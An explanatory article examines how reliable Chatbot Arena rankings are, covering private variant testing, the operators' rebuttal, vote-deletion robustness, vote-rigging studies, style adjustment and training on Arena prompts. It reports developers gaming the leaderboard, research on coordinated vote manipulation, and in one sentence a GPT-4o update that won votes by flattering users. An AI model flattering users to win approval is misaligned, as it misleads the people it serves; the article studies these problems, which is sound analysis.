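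When a developer withholds low scores because they are low, the published scores are a biased sample of all the scores. Showing some models more often than others doesn't cause this problem if the site chooses pairs using only votes it has already recorded. The votes it doesn't collect are then missing at random, and the Bradley–Terry fit allows for that.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two identical models with margins of error of about 21 points would differ by 12 points on average, so chance can easily explain the 17-point gap. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That 38-point gap is probably too large to be chance alone.

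### The operators' reply

In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the site's operators objected most strongly to the claim that private testing could add 100 points to a score. That figure came from a simulation in which Singh and colleagues chose the spread of the variants' scores, and a larger spread gives a larger gain. Their paper is also inconsistent about the gain, giving about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. The operators estimate the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the last figure in the table.

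They also argue that new votes remove the effect of luck on the score. Once a developer has released its chosen variant, the selection does not bias new votes in its favour. If the site keeps the early votes in the fit, an excess of 15 points from 1,000 votes falls to about 5 after 2,000 more votes and to 1.5 after 9,000 more. This is a good answer to the claim that selecting a lucky variant permanently inflates its score. It helps less on launch day, when publicity matters most, and it works only if the public model is the one people tested.

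Meta acknowledged entering a version of Llama 4 optimised for Chatbot Arena, and the ordinary version, Maverick, did much worse when the company submitted it, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*. Collecting more votes on the optimised version would not have made its score accurate for people using Maverick.

Third, the operators argue that a large gain must come from real differences between variants, and that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. Suppose the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points around 1,200, and the standard error is still 10. The best measured score is then about 34 points above 1,200 on average. About 27 of those points come from real differences and 7 from luck, so most of the gain would remain however many new votes were collected.

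That also means fresh votes don't make the ranking fair. Suppose a rival's variants average 1,220 and it releases one without testing it on the site. It would rank below the first developer, whose chosen variant has a true score of about 1,227. The operators reply that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that large companies test more because they build more. They add that they helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, more than they did for xAI or OpenAI.

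It is harder to tell whether everyone knew that every developer could test several variants. The operators say their policy had been public since March 2024, and LMSys (2024) did mention "preview testing" of developers' latest models. But the operators promised to state this explicitly in future, which suggests that the policy had not made it clear.

The dispute over data is partly about which models count as open. The operators criticised a claim that open models received only 8.8% of the data, and gave their own figure of 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree if both groups count as open. The operators don't deny showing the best models more often, which they say improves the site for users. Even if it does, it also gives the companies with those models more prompts.

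The site has since changed some of its rules. A list of retired models has been public since June 2025, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. Under a later policy, LMArena waits for at least 1,000 votes before listing a model, and marks a score as preliminary if the votes came before the model's release. Arena (2026) addresses what happened with Llama 4 by requiring developers to confirm in writing that they will release the tested model, and by removing a model from the ranking if the public version differs.

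The operators have not adopted the critics' main recommendation, to publish the score of every variant. They have always published results only for models the public can use. Even without the unpublished scores, readers could correct for some of the luck if they knew how many variants a developer had tested and how many votes each had received.

### How few votes can change the order

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes an analyst would have to delete to change the leader. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, deleting two moved the lead from one version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to another, and deleting three changed which models were in the top five. They repeated the test on other rankings and on basketball results.

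| Data | Deletions that change first place | Share of data |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Basketball (NBA games) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the two deleted Arena votes, the second-placed GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Surprising results like these influence a Bradley–Terry fit the most. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a win pulls its score up in proportion to 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, while a loss pulls it down in proportion to 0.95, which is 19 times as much.

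Even so, a single vote changes a score only slightly. For a hypothetical model with 5,000 votes and an average $p(1-p)$ of 0.2, where $p$ is its chance of winning each vote, one such loss lowers the score by about 0.95/(5,000 × 0.2) ≈ 0.001 on the logistic scale, or 0.17 points on Arena's scale. Deleting two such losses would change the order only if the models were within about a third of a point of each other. The result is therefore better evidence that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied than that the ranking as a whole was unreliable.

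Huang and colleagues also searched for the most damaging votes to delete, so their figures don't measure how often chance would change the leader. Confidence intervals are a better guide to that, but in some rankings, deleting a small share of votes removed a lead even though the intervals had not overlapped.

MT-bench was the most robust of these rankings. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. It also compared only six models, which may have differed more in performance. Replacing human voters with a language model did not make rankings consistently more or less robust.

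Careless voting can also change the rankings. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

### Coordinated voting

People who want a particular model to rise can also vote dishonestly. Researchers have measured the possible effect using stored votes, to avoid disturbing the real ranking. An early estimate was that moving a model up one place would take more than 10,000 votes, or more than 20,000 near the top. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that hundreds of votes could be enough to improve a model's rank. In a simulation using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, they raised one model 15 places. Under normal voting, the same model rose one place after about 27,000 new votes.

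In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) studied a smaller set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Individual strategies raised models by up to 15 to 20 places, and a combination of strategies raised them by up to 45. Gains of two or three places needed fewer than 2% of the votes. Fleisig and colleagues trace the weakness to the Borda count, a voting rule that the fitted scores follow and that is known to reward tactical voting.

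Changes in rank exaggerate these effects when models have similar scores. In November 2026, 2 points separated seventh place from tenth, so a small change in score could move a model several places. The percentages also come from a much smaller set of votes than the site has now, and the simulations don't fully reproduce its defences, which include limits on voting and checks for bots and unusual patterns. The studies show that the ranking could be manipulated, but they don't show that anyone has manipulated it. Min and colleagues told the operators about the problem in September 2024, before publishing.

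### Adjusting for length and formatting

Long answers with headings, bullet points and bold text may win votes for their appearance. Arena therefore offers an adjustment called style control, which adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\log\frac{P(A\text{ beats }B)}{P(B\text{ beats }A)}=s_A-s_B+\beta^{\top}(x_A-x_B).$$

Here $x_A$ and $x_B$ describe the length and formatting of the two answers, and $\beta$ measures how much each feature affects the vote. The fit can estimate $\beta$ along with the scores because the same model writes longer answers to some prompts than to others, so the votes show whether it wins more often when its answer is relatively long.

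Suppose model A usually writes longer answers than model B and wins 60% of the votes. Without adjusting for length, A leads by $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$, or about 70 points. If the fitted length effect implies that an answer this much longer would win 55% of votes between otherwise equal models, length accounts for $\ln(0.55/0.45)\approx0.20$ of that lead. The adjusted lead is about 0.2, or 36 points.

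But style may be part of what voters want. Headings make a long set of instructions easier to follow, and an answer may be longer because it includes a step that the other left out. The estimate of $\beta$ then includes some of the value of the extra step, and the adjustment lowers A's score for being thorough. If A's extra length is only padding, the unadjusted score is misleading instead. It may not be possible to distinguish these cases from the votes alone.

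Position bias in search is easier to deal with than style bias because the operator can move the same page to a different rank. A similar test for style would require rewriting an answer at a different length or with different formatting, keeping its content the same, and having randomly assigned groups of people vote on each version. That would measure the effect of presentation, but not whether a good ranking should reward it. Someone choosing a chatbot to talk to may want the ordinary score, while someone who will only use the answers inside another program has little reason to care about bold text.

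The adjustment also misses anything it doesn't measure. An answer can win votes by flattering the user, as the GPT-4o update did, without being longer or having more headings. The adjustment changes the predicted gap between two models by adding to their scores. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that this doesn't capture another effect, which is that similar wording and formatting make votes between the models more decisive.

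### Training to win votes

Singh and colleagues tested how much a developer could gain from Arena data. They trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of Arena conversations in their training data. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

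| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose 112% in relative terms, while the knowledge score fell slightly. The operators correctly reply that ArenaHard uses no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show a gain of 112% on the site itself. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a test can rank existing models well and still overstate the gain from training on similar prompts. A language model's judgments may also differ from those of human voters.

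The experiment also doesn't prove gaming, because Arena's prompts come from real users, and a model that learns to answer them may become more useful to similar people elsewhere. There is little reason to expect practice at conversation to raise MMLU scores much, since MMLU measures something else. A stronger test would be to ask people who don't use Arena to compare the three versions on their own work.

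However a model is trained, its score measures how often the site's voters prefer its answers to those of other models. When developers aren't aiming for votes, a high score probably also means that the model is good at a wide range of tasks, since voters bring many kinds of prompt. The score becomes a weaker guide to anything beyond voter preference once developers choose variants by their scores and train on the site's prompts, because a model can then also win by matching the tastes of the site's voters. Meta's optimised version of Llama 4 is the clearest example, because comparing it with the ordinary version shows how much of the score depended on the optimisation.

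### Comparison with other rankings

Agreement between Arena and ArenaHard is weak support for either, because ArenaHard takes its prompts from Arena. Arena's rankings for other tasks are more informative, and they often put the models in a different order. In the week of 5–11 October 2026, no OpenAI model was in the top ten for text, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol came second and fourth in web development. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking but came fourth in web development, 55 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. Arena ran all these rankings, so the differences probably come from the tasks and from who votes on them. A high text score is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model to build websites.

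Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* also ranks models by human judgements. In a March 2026 edition, the chat version of GPT-5.2 shared first place, while a version that reasons at medium length before answering was 11th. For GPT-5, the corresponding positions were 8th and 24th. Voters can thus rank two versions with the same model name far apart, and they don't necessarily prefer the one that reasons more. These positions aren't directly comparable with Arena's from the autumn, because most of the leading models had changed by then.

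In 2026, Arena began measuring factual accuracy as well as preference by adding a factuality score to its text and search rankings, according to Mehr News. The method identifies the checkable claims in an answer and tests whether they are true. This can reveal a model that wins votes with confident errors, but it is of little use for judging answers whose value doesn't depend on checkable facts, such as advice or a poem.
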